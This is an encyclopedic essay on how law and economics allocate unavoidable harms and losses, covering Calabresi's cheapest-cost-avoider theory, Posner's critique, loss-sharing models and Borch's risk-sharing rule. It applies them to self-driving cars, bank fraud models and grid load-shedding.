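# Allocating unavoidable harms to those best able to absorb them in AI decisions

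## Two questions: who is harmed and who pays

Allocating unavoidable harms to those best able to absorb them is a proposal for how automated systems, and the law around them, should deal with losses that nobody can sensibly prevent. In its simplest form, the loss should fall on the party it will disturb least, so a large company should bear it before a household, and an insured owner before an uninsured one. A party is better able to absorb a loss if bearing it reduces its welfare less, because of its wealth, its insurance or its power to pass the cost on in its prices. Lawyers and economists worked out the idea before AI, for accidents on roads and in factories. Its best-known source is the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose theory of accident costs began with a 1961 article. In that article, as Geistfeld recounts in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* (2014), Calabresi complained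 that "risk distribution" meant very little until someone specified which kind.

"Land on" covers two different decisions, though. Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and an engineer opens a sluice that sends the water over a farm instead. A year later, the government uses tax money to pay the farmer for the ruined crop. The engineer's decision was *harm steering*, which is choosing who suffers a harm, before or during an event. The government's decision was *loss allocation*, which is choosing afterwards who pays for the harm, by law, contract or insurance. The two decisions are separate, since the engineer could have flooded a different farm with taxpayers still paying, and the government could have left the farmer with the bill.

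Loss allocation and harm steering are easy to confuse because "let the insured party take it" can describe either. Telling an insurer to pay for a broken leg is loss allocation, whereas breaking the leg of the person who has insurance is harm steering.

### When a harm counts as unavoidable

Sometimes every available option hurts someone. The water is already coming, and the engineer can only send it one way or another.

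Economists also treat a harm as unavoidable when the losses from preventing it would exceed the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* illustrates this with a speed limit of 5 miles per hour. It would greatly reduce traffic accidents, but food would spoil on the way to the shops and ambulances would be slow. No country adopts such a limit, so every country with cars accepts some road deaths that it could physically prevent.

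Whether a harm is unavoidable in this wider sense depends on the price of preventing it and on the values someone assigns to lives and convenience. A cheaper brake or a higher value for a life can make an unavoidable harm avoidable. Timing also matters, because a crash that is unavoidable one second before impact may have been avoidable a month earlier, when the owner skipped an inspection.

### What money can and cannot move

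A bank that refunds a stolen £500 puts the customer roughly back where they were. Financial losses can also be divided among many people, which is called *loss spreading*. For example, an insurer can collect £1 from each of a million policyholders to cover a £1 million loss that would have ruined any one of them. A million people can likewise each run a one-in-a-million risk of a broken leg, but if the break happens, one person bears the whole injury.

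Courts openly admit that money cannot repair every harm. In *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963), the House of Lords considered damages for a woman whose injuries had left her barely conscious. Lord Reid, who dissented on how to set the award, said that money can make good the loss to an estate, but "a dead man cannot be compensated". Judges still routinely describe damages as making the victim whole, as Encarnacion notes in *Two Conceptions of Repair*, although nobody can undo the loss of a limb.

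Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, put the difference into economic terms. Write $U_b(W)$ for a person's wellbeing with wealth $W$ and some valued thing intact, and $U_a(W)$ for their wellbeing with the same wealth and the thing gone. Full compensation is the sum $C$ that solves

$$U_a(W + C) = U_b(W).$$

For a stolen phone, $C$ is the price of a new phone, whether the owner is rich or poor. For health or a child's life, which have no market price, $C$ varies with the person's wealth, and sometimes no finite sum solves the equation.

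The same model implies that how much insurance people hold is a poor guide to how badly a bodily loss would hurt them. Offered cover at a fair price (one equal to the average payout), a sensible buyer shifts money from the future without the loss to the future with it, until an extra pound does equal good in both. That means full cover for the phone but typically less for an arm, because extra money after the accident cannot buy the arm back. The buyer might insure only the lost earnings. In one of Cook and Graham's cases, a household wants life insurance on a wage earner but a negative amount on a small child, who brings in no money and costs a good deal to raise, even though the parents would give almost anything to keep the child alive.

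Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, suggests that courts should set damages for such losses based on how reasonable people respond to the risk of them. If a reasonable person would spend £100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, damages for a death would be £1 million. This gives courts a figure to award, but the money would not leave a bereaved family as well off as if their child had lived.

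Loss allocation can nearly erase the effects of harm steering when the harm is financial. If a bank refunds every customer in full, it hardly matters which one the thief picked. With a bodily injury, someone else can pay for the treatment, the lost wages and an award for suffering, but the person the harm was steered toward is still injured.

### Three running examples

A self-driving car cannot stop in time and must hit either a new, heavy SUV or a small, fifteen-year-old hatchback. The people in the struck vehicle could be hurt, and so could the self-driving car's passengers. The victims' insurers, the self-driving car's owner or its manufacturer could pay. "Best able to absorb" can refer to physical protection or to ability to pay. It seems to favour hitting the SUV, whose frame protects its occupants better, and making the manufacturer pay. But physical protection doesn't imply wealth,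 since the driver of a sturdy van may be broke. If insurance were the test, the car would aim for whichever owner had the better policy. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), points out that optimising a crash usually means limiting property damage or injury, and only exceptionally means choosing who dies. A typical crash therefore involves both losses that money can repair and losses that it cannot.

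A bank's fraud model gives each payment a risk score, and the bank stops payments that score above a threshold. Some honest payments look suspicious and some fraudulent ones look ordinary, so lowering the threshold blocks more honest payments and raising it lets more fraud through. A blocked payment can leave a tenant's rent unpaid, and a missed fraud can empty a pensioner's account. The customer or the bank could pay for these losses, or the bank could spread them across all its customers through fees. At first sight, the bank should bear the fraud losses because it can spread them widely, and if it must hold up some honest payments, it should pick customers for whom a delay is a nuisance rather than a crisis.

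According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, thieves took £1.28 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which the account holder never approved the payment. British rules already shift part of the loss to banks, which since October 2024 have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a thief tricks someone into sending the money themselves. UK Finance, which wants technology companies to share the cost, reports that victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the scheme in its first year.

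However, 39% of recent victims in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) said they had received nothing. The two figures can both be right. The bank figure covers money that falls under the rules, whereas the survey counts people, most of whom had lost less than £200, and about half of those without a refund had never tried to get one. A rule about who should pay therefore doesn't determine who bears the loss. In the same survey, 83% of adults said they would happily accept slight delays to their payments in return for security, though a slight delay is much milder than a refusal on the day the rent is due.

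Suppose that on a cold evening demand for electricity exceeds supply, and the software controlling the grid must disconnect some districts or risk a collapse of the whole network. Households could lose their heating, a shop its frozen stock, and a factory a day's output, and a patient on a ventilator at home could die. The grid company, its customers (through their tariffs), business insurers or the government could pay for the losses. One switch serves a whole district, so disconnecting a factory could also cut power to a ventilator next door. This complicates the apparent case for disconnecting an industrial estate with generators and insurance before a block of electrically heated flats.

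### Liability and insurance

All three examples involve guesses about the future. The usual measure is *expected loss*, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £20,000 is an expected loss of £20.

The law of liability determines whether a party that harms another must pay. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes two basic rules. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under *negligence*, the more common rule, the injurer pays only if he took less care than a reasonable person would have, even if he meant well. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the case of a farmer whose hayrick was in danger of catching fire. He did his best to reduce the danger but made it worse, and he had to pay for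 the damage to his neighbour's cottages.

A small calculation brings out how the rules differ. In Shavell's model the injurer spends $x$ on care, an accident then happens with probability $p(x)$ and does harm $h$, and the aim is to make the total, $x + p(x)h$, as small as possible. Take a firm whose activity can do £1,000 of harm:

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
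|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10% | £100 | £100 |
| £30 | 6% | £60 | £90 |
| £60 | 4% | £40 | £100 |

The best choice is to spend £30. A further £30 would prevent only £20 of expected harm, so the remaining £60 is unavoidable in the economist's sense. If a court treats £30 as reasonable care, the firm will spend £30 under either rule. Under strict liability that amount minimises its total cost, and under negligence it is enough to avoid paying for the harm. In this simple setting, the choice of rule therefore affects only who bears the £60, which is the firm under strict liability and the victims under negligence.

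In practice, courts misjudge care. Shavell adds that under a negligence rule, firms do too much of a risky activity, because each round costs this firm £30 but costs everyone, including the firm, £90 in total. An injurer may also have too little money to pay.

Insurance then moves the loss again. *First-party insurance* covers the buyer's own losses, as when a homeowner insures against fire. *Third-party*, or liability, *insurance* covers what the buyer owes to others. With either kind, the person who legally bears a loss may pay little beyond the premium. That can make people less careful, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers can charge careless customers more if they can observe how careful each customer is. Otherwise, policies typically leave part of the loss with the buyer.

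Moving a loss from one party to another also costs money. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance compensates victims far more cheaply, and he concludes that liability must be justified largely by the care it encourages.

### What changes when the choice is in software

An engineer has months to write the rule for swerving, while a human driver has perhaps a second to react, and few people would call the driver's reaction a policy. German criminal law can spare someone punishment for harming another person to avert a present danger, but Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren* (on collision cases in autonomous driving), argues that no such danger exists while the programmer is at work. On this analysis, the programmer instead creates the danger for whomever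 the car later hits. Writing such choices in advance is not wholly new, since grid operators had plans for rotating blackouts long before they had AI. It is a larger change for cars and payments, where whoever was driving or working at the counter used to decide case by case where harm would fall.

An AI system also applies the same rule to every case. Bank clerks differ in whom they distrust, so some of their biases cancel out. A fraud model that flags people with irregular wages slightly too often will stop their payments at every branch, month after month, so a small error in the threshold keeps shifting harm from other customers onto them.

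Other people can also examine the rule. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for instance, describes driving software that multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, once for its own car and once for the other road user. Because the two figures are separate, an outsider can ask how much weight each one gets. Many AI systems have no such formula, only millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. An inspector can still give a fraud model two payments that differ only in the customer's bank balance and see whether it blocks just one of them.

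## Calabresi's theory of accident costs

When Calabresi studied law at Yale in the 1950s, most American scholars of tort law (the law under which accident victims sue) treated it as a way to compensate the injured. Drivers and factories carried insurance, so these scholars doubted that the threat of liability made anyone more careful. In *Neologisms Revisited*, Calabresi (2005) recalls that his teacher Fleming James wanted to rebuild tort law around insurance and took no interest in deterrence.

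James also helped build the case for making manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. A large part of that case was that a manufacturer could spread the loss instead of leaving it with one victim. Hackney (2014), in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, describes Calabresi's early work as a blend of this policy with the new economic analysis of law. Calabresi shared his teacher's interest in spreading losses, but he also wanted to know how rules about who pays would change the number of accidents. He wrote his article on this question in 1957, as a student. The editors of the *Yale Law Journal* found it very peculiar, and it didn't appear until 1961.

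### Three meanings of "risk distribution"

Geistfeld explains that the 1961 article separated three meanings of "risk distribution": the effect of liability on how society uses its scarce resources, the spreading of losses across society, and the pursuit of a distribution that people think desirable.

Three schemes for paying for accidents between cars and pedestrians all "distribute risk", but they have little else in common. If car buyers have to pay, cars cost more and people buy fewer, which changes how society uses its resources. If the government instead compensates every injured pedestrian out of general taxation, that spreads the losses about as widely as possible, but it doesn't change the price of cars, so it does nothing to reduce driving. A levy on the hundred richest drivers would spread the losses much less, though someone who wants the rich to pay would prefer it.

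In a footnote, Calabresi also questioned why everyone treats a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving and not of walking. Both people had to be there for the accident to happen. He cut a longer discussion of this point after an economist on the Yale faculty told him it was wrong. The economist Ronald Coase published the same idea at about the same time, in an article that became far more famous. The idea matters here because, if both parties contribute to an accident, causation alone cannot settle who should pay.

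### Primary, secondary and tertiary costs

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi turned these distinctions into a framework for comparing systems of accident law. The aim was to minimize the total cost of accidents, including the cost of avoiding them, but fairness limits what a government may do to cut costs.

*Primary costs* depend on how many accidents happen and how severe they are. A government can reduce them by banning dangerous conduct, such as speeding, or by making people pay for the accidents that their activities cause. James's generation had dismissed payment as a deterrent because the insurer pays. Calabresi replied that insurance might weaken the effect on how carefully an individual drives without removing the effect on how many people take up an activity. An insured motorcyclist may ride no more carefully than an uninsured one, but if motorcycle insurance is expensive,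 fewer people buy motorcycles.

*Secondary costs* are the hardship of bearing losses after accidents have happened. One way to reduce them is loss spreading, among many people, as insurers do, or over time, as when someone repays a debt over twenty years. The other is to charge a *deep pocket*, a party rich enough that a given loss hurts it less than it would hurt others. A billionaire who pays all of a $100,000 hospital bill hasn't spread the loss. The case for charging him depends on the assumption that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

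Calabresi later said it was awkward to have put spreading losses and fairness between rich and poor under one heading. He had grouped them because James did, and the book was partly an answer to James.

*Tertiary costs* are the costs of running the system, such as lawyers, courts and insurers' paperwork. The nineteenth-century jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a loss should stay with the person who suffers it unless there is a good reason to move it, since moving it costs money. Calabresi noticed that this is no longer obvious when there are good reasons to move many losses. Suppose injurers are at fault in 90 crashes out of 100, and fault is expensive to prove. If victims bear the losses at first, there will be 90 expensive lawsuits. If injurers pay from the start, only the 10 exceptions need a lawsuit, but money has to change hands in every case, so which rule is cheaper depends on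 the figures.

Calabresi thought the book's achievement was considering these goals together. The tax-funded scheme for pedestrians keeps secondary costs low and may be cheap to run, but it gives no one a reason to drive less. Leaving every loss with whoever could have prevented it might reduce accidents but bankrupt more people.

### Finding the cheapest cost avoider

To reduce primary costs, someone has to decide which precautions are worth taking. Under the law of negligence, that job falls to a court. Learned Hand, an American judge, gave the best-known formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. If $P$ is the probability of the accident, $L$ the resulting loss and $B$ the burden of preventing it, then the barge owner is negligent when

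$$B < PL.$$

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, show that the formula can go wrong even when everyone has perfect information. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 and the victim for $50. At the time, a victim who had also been negligent usually recovered nothing. Knowing this, the injurer can save his $5, because the victim will either spend $50 or lose the lawsuit. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary. Abolishing the victim's duty of care creates the opposite problem, since victims who could prevent an accident more cheaply than injurers would have no reason to do so.

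They then reverse Hand's formula, so that the injurer pays for every accident except those the victim could have prevented for less than they cost. With perfect information, the reversed test prevents accidents just as well as Hand's. The only difference is that victims bear the unavoidable harms under Hand's test and injurers bear them under the reversed one, as with negligence and strict liability in Shavell's model. So when courts adopted Hand's test, they also decided, intentionally or not, who would pay for unavoidable harm.

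Judges lack perfect information and may misjudge $B$, $P$ or $L$. Calabresi and Hirschoff therefore propose that the court stop calculating whether prevention was worthwhile. It should decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party, the *cheapest cost avoider*, bears the loss and decides for itself whether prevention is worthwhile.

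One of their examples is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. To find the cheapest cost avoider, a court would consider what each side can know and do about the risk. The manufacturer can print the odds on the label, but a user who reads them still can't tell whether she is the one in a million. Users can also do little to prevent the injury, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer product or a test that identifies the people at risk. The manufacturer should therefore pay, and it can weigh the cost of lost legs against the cost of research.

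Suppose the manufacturer sells a reliable test with the product. If the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes, a user who tests positive can buy another brand, so she is probably the cheapest cost avoider. If it is the only drug that will keep her alive, the test does not help her, because she has no choice. The manufacturer can still look for a safer drug, and it should still pay.

This does not depend on who is to blame. A person who drives a lawnmower along a road may have an excellent reason, but he bears the loss if it goes wrong because he knows more about that unusual use than the manufacturer does. A worker who handles a machine carelessly may still have a claim against his employer, because the employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse.

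Sometimes a court can't tell who the cheapest cost avoider is. Calabresi proposed that it then look for the "best briber", the party that can most easily find the right decision-maker and pay it to change its behaviour. He later ranked the options by how much the authorities need to know. Banning conduct requires the most knowledge, judging fault somewhat less, picking the best decision-maker less again, and picking the best briber the least.

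### When prevention and absorption conflict

The party best able to prevent a loss is often not the one best able to bear it. Suppose a victim faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, or an expected loss of $1,000. Only the victim can halve that chance, by spending $200. This is worth doing because it cuts the expected loss by $500. The victim is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, but a large insured firm could absorb the loss far more easily.

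Let $R$ be the victim's *risk premium*, the amount above the expected loss that the victim would pay to eliminate the risk that remains after taking care. Let $A$ be the administrative cost of moving the loss to the firm. The firm is so large that its risk premium is roughly zero.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Precaution | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim bears the loss and takes care | $500 | $200 | $R$ | $700 + R$ |
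| Firm bears the loss and the victim takes no care | $1,000 | $0 | $A$ | $1,000 + A$ |

The victim should bear the loss only if $700 + R < 1{,}000 + A$, which means

$$R < 300 + A.$$

Suppose $A$ is $150. A wealthy victim who would pay only $100 to be rid of the remaining risk should keep it, because the total is then $800 instead of $1,150. For a family that the loss would ruin, $R$ might be $900. Leaving the loss with the family would then bring the total to $1,600, so it is better to charge the firm, even though the family stops taking a precaution worth taking. The expense of moving money also matters. Shavell cites costs of a dollar or more per dollar paid out for the liability system, which would make $A$ at least $1,000. The victim should then bear the loss whenever $R$ is below $1,300.

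The conflict largely disappears if a court can check whether the victim spent the $200. The firm could then compensate only victims who took care, so victims would take care to stay covered, and the total would be $700 plus the cost of moving the money and checking. The conflict also disappears if no precaution exists. The expected loss is then $1,000 whoever pays, and the firm should pay whenever moving the loss costs less than the victim's risk premium. The proposal to send losses to the best absorber is therefore strongest when harms are unavoidable and weakest when people wrongly believe they are.

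Calabresi and Hirschoff didn't settle how much weight courts should give to loss spreading and wealth. Courts might consider these factors in every case, only when it is unclear who could best prevent the accident, or even when the answer is clear and points to a different party. They suspected that courts had long used these factors to decide unclear cases, and had fairly often let them override prevention. Some judges resisted. In 1965 an Oregon court declined to base strict product liability on risk spreading because the argument proved too much. A big company can spread almost any loss, including those it had nothing to do with.

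In 2005, Calabresi was firmer about the case where charging one party rather than another spreads a loss better, or redistributes wealth as society wants, without weakening prevention. He thought charging that party might well be cheaper than pursuing those aims separately through taxes and benefits.

### Posner's reassessment

Richard Posner, a federal judge and another founder of the economic analysis of law, criticized *The Costs of Accidents* in a 1970 review. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), he called the book a classic but stood by most of his criticisms.

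One of them concerns secondary costs. When an insurer pays a victim, money moves from one group to another, and society as a whole is no poorer. Posner concludes that leaving a victim uncompensated isn't a cost in itself. The only real cost is the "loading" on an insurance policy, the part of the premium that pays for running the insurer and not for claims. In the example above, a potential victim could buy a policy, which would reduce $R$ to the loading.

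This is a fair correction for people who insure, though they might then skip the $200 precaution unless the insurer rewards it. For people who don't insure, $R$ doesn't shrink. An uninsured family that loses its house suffers a real fall in welfare, even if no further resources are lost. Calabresi believed that people left to themselves buy too little insurance. Posner objects that Calabresi offered no evidence for this and ignored disability benefits, employee welfare plans and free hospital care. They disagree partly about how many victims these sources fail to cover, which varies by country and by kind of loss.

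Posner also questions the deep pocket. Economists accept that an extra dollar means less to a person as they get richer. But people may differ in how much they get out of money, so an extra dollar may not mean less to a given rich person than to a given poor one. If the rich person gets more out of a dollar, taking it from him could reduce total welfare.

Posner mainly objects that Calabresi called the fault system (liability for negligence) "absurd" without studying how it worked or settling on a replacement. He cites later research indicating that negligence liability reduces accidents, partly by raising the insurance premiums of people who cause them. He also doubts Calabresi's claim that workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault, had greatly reduced accidents at work. It may even have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful (an example of moral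 hazard).

Calabresi, speaking at the same conference, accepted much of this. He said that the book should have listed fault as one of four approaches that could work equally well in theory, and that only evidence could show which works best in practice. He kept one argument against fault. If people could judge costs as negligence law expects them to, they would take every worthwhile precaution and courts would almost never find anyone negligent, yet courts regularly do. As Calabresi admitted, this shows that the fault system is imperfect, not that another system would work better. Posner's view that the framework has lasted better than the proposals for reform seems right, and the debate about absorbing losses needs the framework.

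### Sharing losses when everyone was careful

Calabresi's test assigns the loss to one party. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, argue that splitting the loss is sometimes better. They look at accidents that happen even though both sides took proper care, such as a collision in fog between two sober drivers who kept to the speed limit. Courts can often check how carefully someone drove on the day, but they find it much harder to judge whether that person should have driven so often. This matters because more driving leads to more accidents.

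In their model, the injurer chooses an amount of activity $z$ and the victim chooses $u$. These are worth $w(z)$ and $b(u)$ to them. An accident happens with probability $q(z,u)$ and causes a loss $L$, of which the injurer pays a share $\sigma$. With care held at the proper level, each side tries to maximise its own benefit minus its own share of the expected loss:

$$U_T = w(z) - \sigma\, q(z,u)\,L, \qquad U_V = b(u) - (1-\sigma)\, q(z,u)\,L.$$

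If $\sigma$ is 1, the injurer bears the full cost of the accidents and the victim bears none, and if $\sigma$ is 0, the reverse is true. In either case, the side that bears none of the cost does too much of the activity that contributes to accidents.

Splitting accident losses between the parties can reduce the total loss to society. In a simple example, a truck firm and a car driver each have four possible trips, worth $1, $3, $7 and $9 to them. Every trip adds $10 to the expected accident loss, so none is worth making. If the truck firm pays for all accidents, it makes no trips, but the car driver makes all four. Those trips are worth $20 and cost $40, so society loses $20. If they split the losses equally, each faces a charge of $5 per trip and makes only the $7 and $9 trips. These four trips are worth $32 in total and cost $40, so society loses $8.

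Splitting the loss is not always best. On a trail that cyclists and pedestrians share, accidents are likely because the two groups mix. It may be better to put the whole loss on one group, so that it mostly stays away. Carbonara and colleagues also favour putting the whole loss on one side when one side's activity is much riskier than the other's and the two are otherwise alike.

They treat the cheapest cost avoider as a bundle of six factors, including which party is the "best risk bearer". Other things being equal, a risk-averse victim should not have to bear the loss if the injurer can bear it easily, and two risk-averse parties should share it. Unlike ordinary insurance, this sharing need not make people careless, because it protects only those who took proper care, though courts must be able to tell who did. They concede that courts would struggle to measure how much each party dislikes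 risk, and that deciding cases on that basis might seem unfair.

However, using "cheapest cost avoider" to cover risk bearing as well as prevention obscures which of the two decided a case. Calabresi kept prevention and hardship apart so that he could weigh one against the other. In the $100,000 example, the victim is plainly better able to prevent the harm, and the firm is better able to absorb it.

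### AI and the person at the point of injury

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that this analysis relied on the same party being best able to prevent a harm and best placed to judge whether prevention was worthwhile. That was often true in older kinds of accident. When an AI system is involved, however, the doctor, driver or loan officer at the point of injury often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no meaningful control over the risks built into the system.

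A clerk who reviews the payments that a bank's fraud model has stopped can release any one of them, including a tenant's rent. But the clerk sees one payment at a time and may never notice that the model stops too many people with irregular wages. The team that monitors the model can see that pattern across thousands of customers and change the threshold, so there is a stronger case for holding the team responsible when a tenant misses rent.

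Segal would place liability on what he calls the Best Algorithmic Risk Governor, the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern the risks of the system as a whole. Signs that a party fits this role include control over training data, model design and monitoring, and a view of harm across a whole population.

Segal's argument applies Calabresi's idea more than it rejects it, despite the title. It builds on Calabresi and Hirschoff, who already required the payer to be able both to judge the risk and to act on it. The clerk can do neither for the system as a whole. In the difficult cases, several companies share control. A software firm may train the fraud model while the bank sets the threshold and receives the complaints. If a court can't tell which of them could have prevented the harm more cheaply, it could use Calabresi's idea of the best briber and make the bank pay, since the bank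 can demand a better model from its supplier or switch suppliers.

The party that controls an AI system may still be poorly placed to absorb the cost of accidents. For example, a startup with five employees might design a diagnostic model for a large, well-insured hospital chain. The startup controls the training data and the design, but one serious claim could bankrupt it. Making the startup pay for harms gives the party best able to prevent them a reason to be careful, at least up to the value of the company, but may leave patients uncompensated. If the hospitals pay instead, patients are compensated, but the model improves only if the hospitals put pressure on the startup.

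### From the bill to the victim

Calabresi considers two problems of loss allocation that every system of accident law has to solve: who should be responsible for the costs of accidents, and how to value those costs. His book has a chapter called *What Is the Cost?*, though he later regretted writing so little about how societies come to value one thing over another.

Harm steering is different from deciding who pays for a harm. Suppose a self-driving car must hit either a new SUV or an old hatchback, and its manufacturer is both the cheapest cost avoider and the best absorber. On Calabresi's theory, the manufacturer should pay whichever vehicle the car hits. The aim of reducing primary costs gives the manufacturer a reason to design the car to choose the milder crash. Insurance and deep pockets matter only when there is a loss to pay for, so the SUV owner's good insurance is not a reason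 to hit the SUV.

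## How to measure who can best absorb a loss

Losing $10,000 would ruin some people and barely inconvenience others. Economists explain the difference with *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. The first dollars pay for food and rent, and later ones pay for a nicer holiday. The same loss therefore does less harm to someone who has more money left.

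A common way to put numbers on this is to assume that wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of wealth, $U(W) = \ln W$. Doubling a person's wealth then always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. A loss of $L$ costs

$$\ln W - \ln(W - L).$$

Measured by the natural logarithm of wealth, a $10,000 loss is 0.693 units for someone with $20,000 and 0.010 units for someone with $1,000,000. The units mean nothing by themselves, but the first figure is 69 times the second.

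If 1,000 people with $20,000 each pay $10 towards the loss, they give up about 0.0005 units each, or 0.500 in total. That is less than 0.693, but still about fifty times what the millionaire would give up by bearing the loss alone. Adding more contributors with $20,000 each would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 10,000/20,000, or 0.5, however many of them share the loss.

One large loss causes more hardship than many small losses that add up to the same amount, so loss spreading helps most when a loss would take nearly everything a person has. A $19,000 loss would cause about 3.00 units of hardship if it fell on one person with $20,000, but only 0.95 units in total if it were divided among 1,000 such people. Spreading adds little when the loss already falls on a deep pocket. If a millionaire is paying the $10,000, dividing it among 1,000 millionaires would barely reduce the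 hardship.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

These totals add up the wellbeing of different people, but we can't tell from people's behaviour how one person's units compare with another's. If the millionaire's utility were $100 \ln W$ instead of $\ln W$, she would make the same choices about insurance and investments. But the $10,000 loss would lower her utility by 1.005 units, more than it lowers the poorer person's.

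Posner doubts the deep-pockets argument because a rich person may get more out of money than a poor one, which would mean a higher multiplier for the rich person. This possibility matters less as the gap in wealth grows. To reverse the ranking above, the millionaire's multiplier would have to be at least 69. If the two people had $20,000 and $30,000, a multiplier of 1.7 for the richer one would be enough. These comparisons are therefore fairly reliable between a household and a billionaire, but unreliable between two households.

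Some economists would keep such comparisons out of the law. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, lists three standards that scholars use to judge a rule. The first is the total wellbeing of society, and it is the only one that requires adding one person's wellbeing to another's. Under the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement only if it makes nobody worse off. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

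The choice of standard affects the result. In 1992 Arlen argued that wealthier defendants should have to take more care. According to *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2025), Miceli and Segerson later traced that conclusion to the assumption that moving money from rich to poor is a gain in itself. Without that assumption, and with insurance available at no extra cost, the defendant's wealth doesn't affect how much care they should have to take.

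The risk premium can measure ability to absorb a loss without comparing wellbeing, because it depends only on what each person would pay. For a 1% chance of the $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $100. With logarithmic utility, the person with $20,000 would pay up to $138 to be rid of the risk, and the millionaire up to $100.50. Subtracting the expected loss gives risk premiums of $38 and $0.50.

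| Who bears the $10,000 loss | Total fall in utility if it happens | Total risk premium for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One person with $20,000 | 0.693 | $38 |
| 1,000 people with $20,000, paying $10 each | 0.500 | under $0.03 |
| One person with $1,000,000 | 0.010 | $0.50 |

The two measures give different answers about who can best absorb the loss. Total utility is higher if the millionaire pays, but risk premiums are lower if the 1,000 poorer people share the loss, because $10 is too small for any of them to worry about in advance. The risk premium measures only the burden of uncertainty, so it counts $10,000 collected from people of modest means as no worse than $10,000 from a millionaire. Anyone who writes "best able to absorb" into a law or a program therefore has to decide whether the aim includes redistribution.

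Risk premiums also depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. Franzoni considers a person with an income of $70,000 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000, which is an expected loss of $500. Using a fairly low estimate of risk aversion, he calculates that this person would pay $583 to remove the risk. With logarithmic utility, the figure would be about $870. Published estimates of the risk-aversion coefficient he uses range from roughly 0.2 to 4.5, and at 4 the same person would pay about $7,700.

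### Borch's rule for sharing a risk

Several parties can often share a loss, so the best answer may be to assign each a percentage of it. The Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out the condition for efficient sharing while studying how insurance companies trade risks among themselves. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), he treated uncertainty as a commodity with a price. He restated the sharing rule in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (1985) and noted that earlier work by Kenneth Arrow already contained it.

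Let $y_r$ be the wealth that party $r$ ends up with in a given outcome, and $u_r'(y_r)$ the value to that party of one more dollar. Sharing is efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, when for every pair of parties $r$ and $s$ the ratio

$$\frac{u_r'(y_r)}{u_s'(y_s)}$$

is the same in every outcome.

Suppose a storm is as likely as not. An extra dollar is worth 2 units to Ana if the storm comes and 1 if it doesn't, and 1 unit to Ben either way. Ben could promise Ana $1 if the storm comes in return for $1.50 if it doesn't. Both would gain on average, so the original arrangement was inefficient. They can keep making such deals until a dollar's value to Ana, divided by its value to Ben, is the same with or without a storm. This ratio need not be one, because Ana may be poorer than Ben in either case. Borch's rule requires only that the ratio be the same in every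 outcome, so it doesn't determine how wealth should be divided between people.

The rule becomes simple when each party has *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that the amount it would pay to avoid a given gamble doesn't change with its wealth. Each party then has a fixed *risk tolerance* $c_r$, in dollars, and the value of an extra dollar to it is proportional to $e^{-y_r/c_r}$. Under efficient sharing, party $r$ bears the fraction

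$$\frac{c_r}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

of any loss. Fixed payments agreed in advance can compensate those who take the larger shares.

Suppose a fraud model has a 1% chance of missing a $100,000 theft from a shop's account. The shop has a risk tolerance of $50,000, the software firm that built the model $150,000, and the bank $800,000. Their efficient shares of the loss are 5%, 15% and 80%, so they would pay $5,000, $15,000 and $80,000, each a tenth of the payer's risk tolerance. An extra dollar would therefore become about 10.5% more valuable to all three if the model missed the theft, so the ratios between the dollar's value to each of them would stay constant, as Borch's rule requires.

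| Who bears the $100,000 loss | Total risk premium |
|---|---|
| Shop alone | $2,097 |
| Software firm alone | $415 |
| Equal thirds | $185 |
| Bank alone | $64 |
| Shares of 5%, 15% and 80% | $51 |

Splitting the loss equally is worse than leaving it all with the bank, because a third of the loss is still a lot for the shop. The efficient split is only $13 better than leaving it all with the bank. If a three-way agreement costs more than that to write and enforce, the bank should bear the whole loss. When one party is much more tolerant of risk than the others, the exact shares matter little as long as that party bears most of the loss. Borch notes that a party that doesn't mind risk at all should carry all of it.

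### When insurance is available

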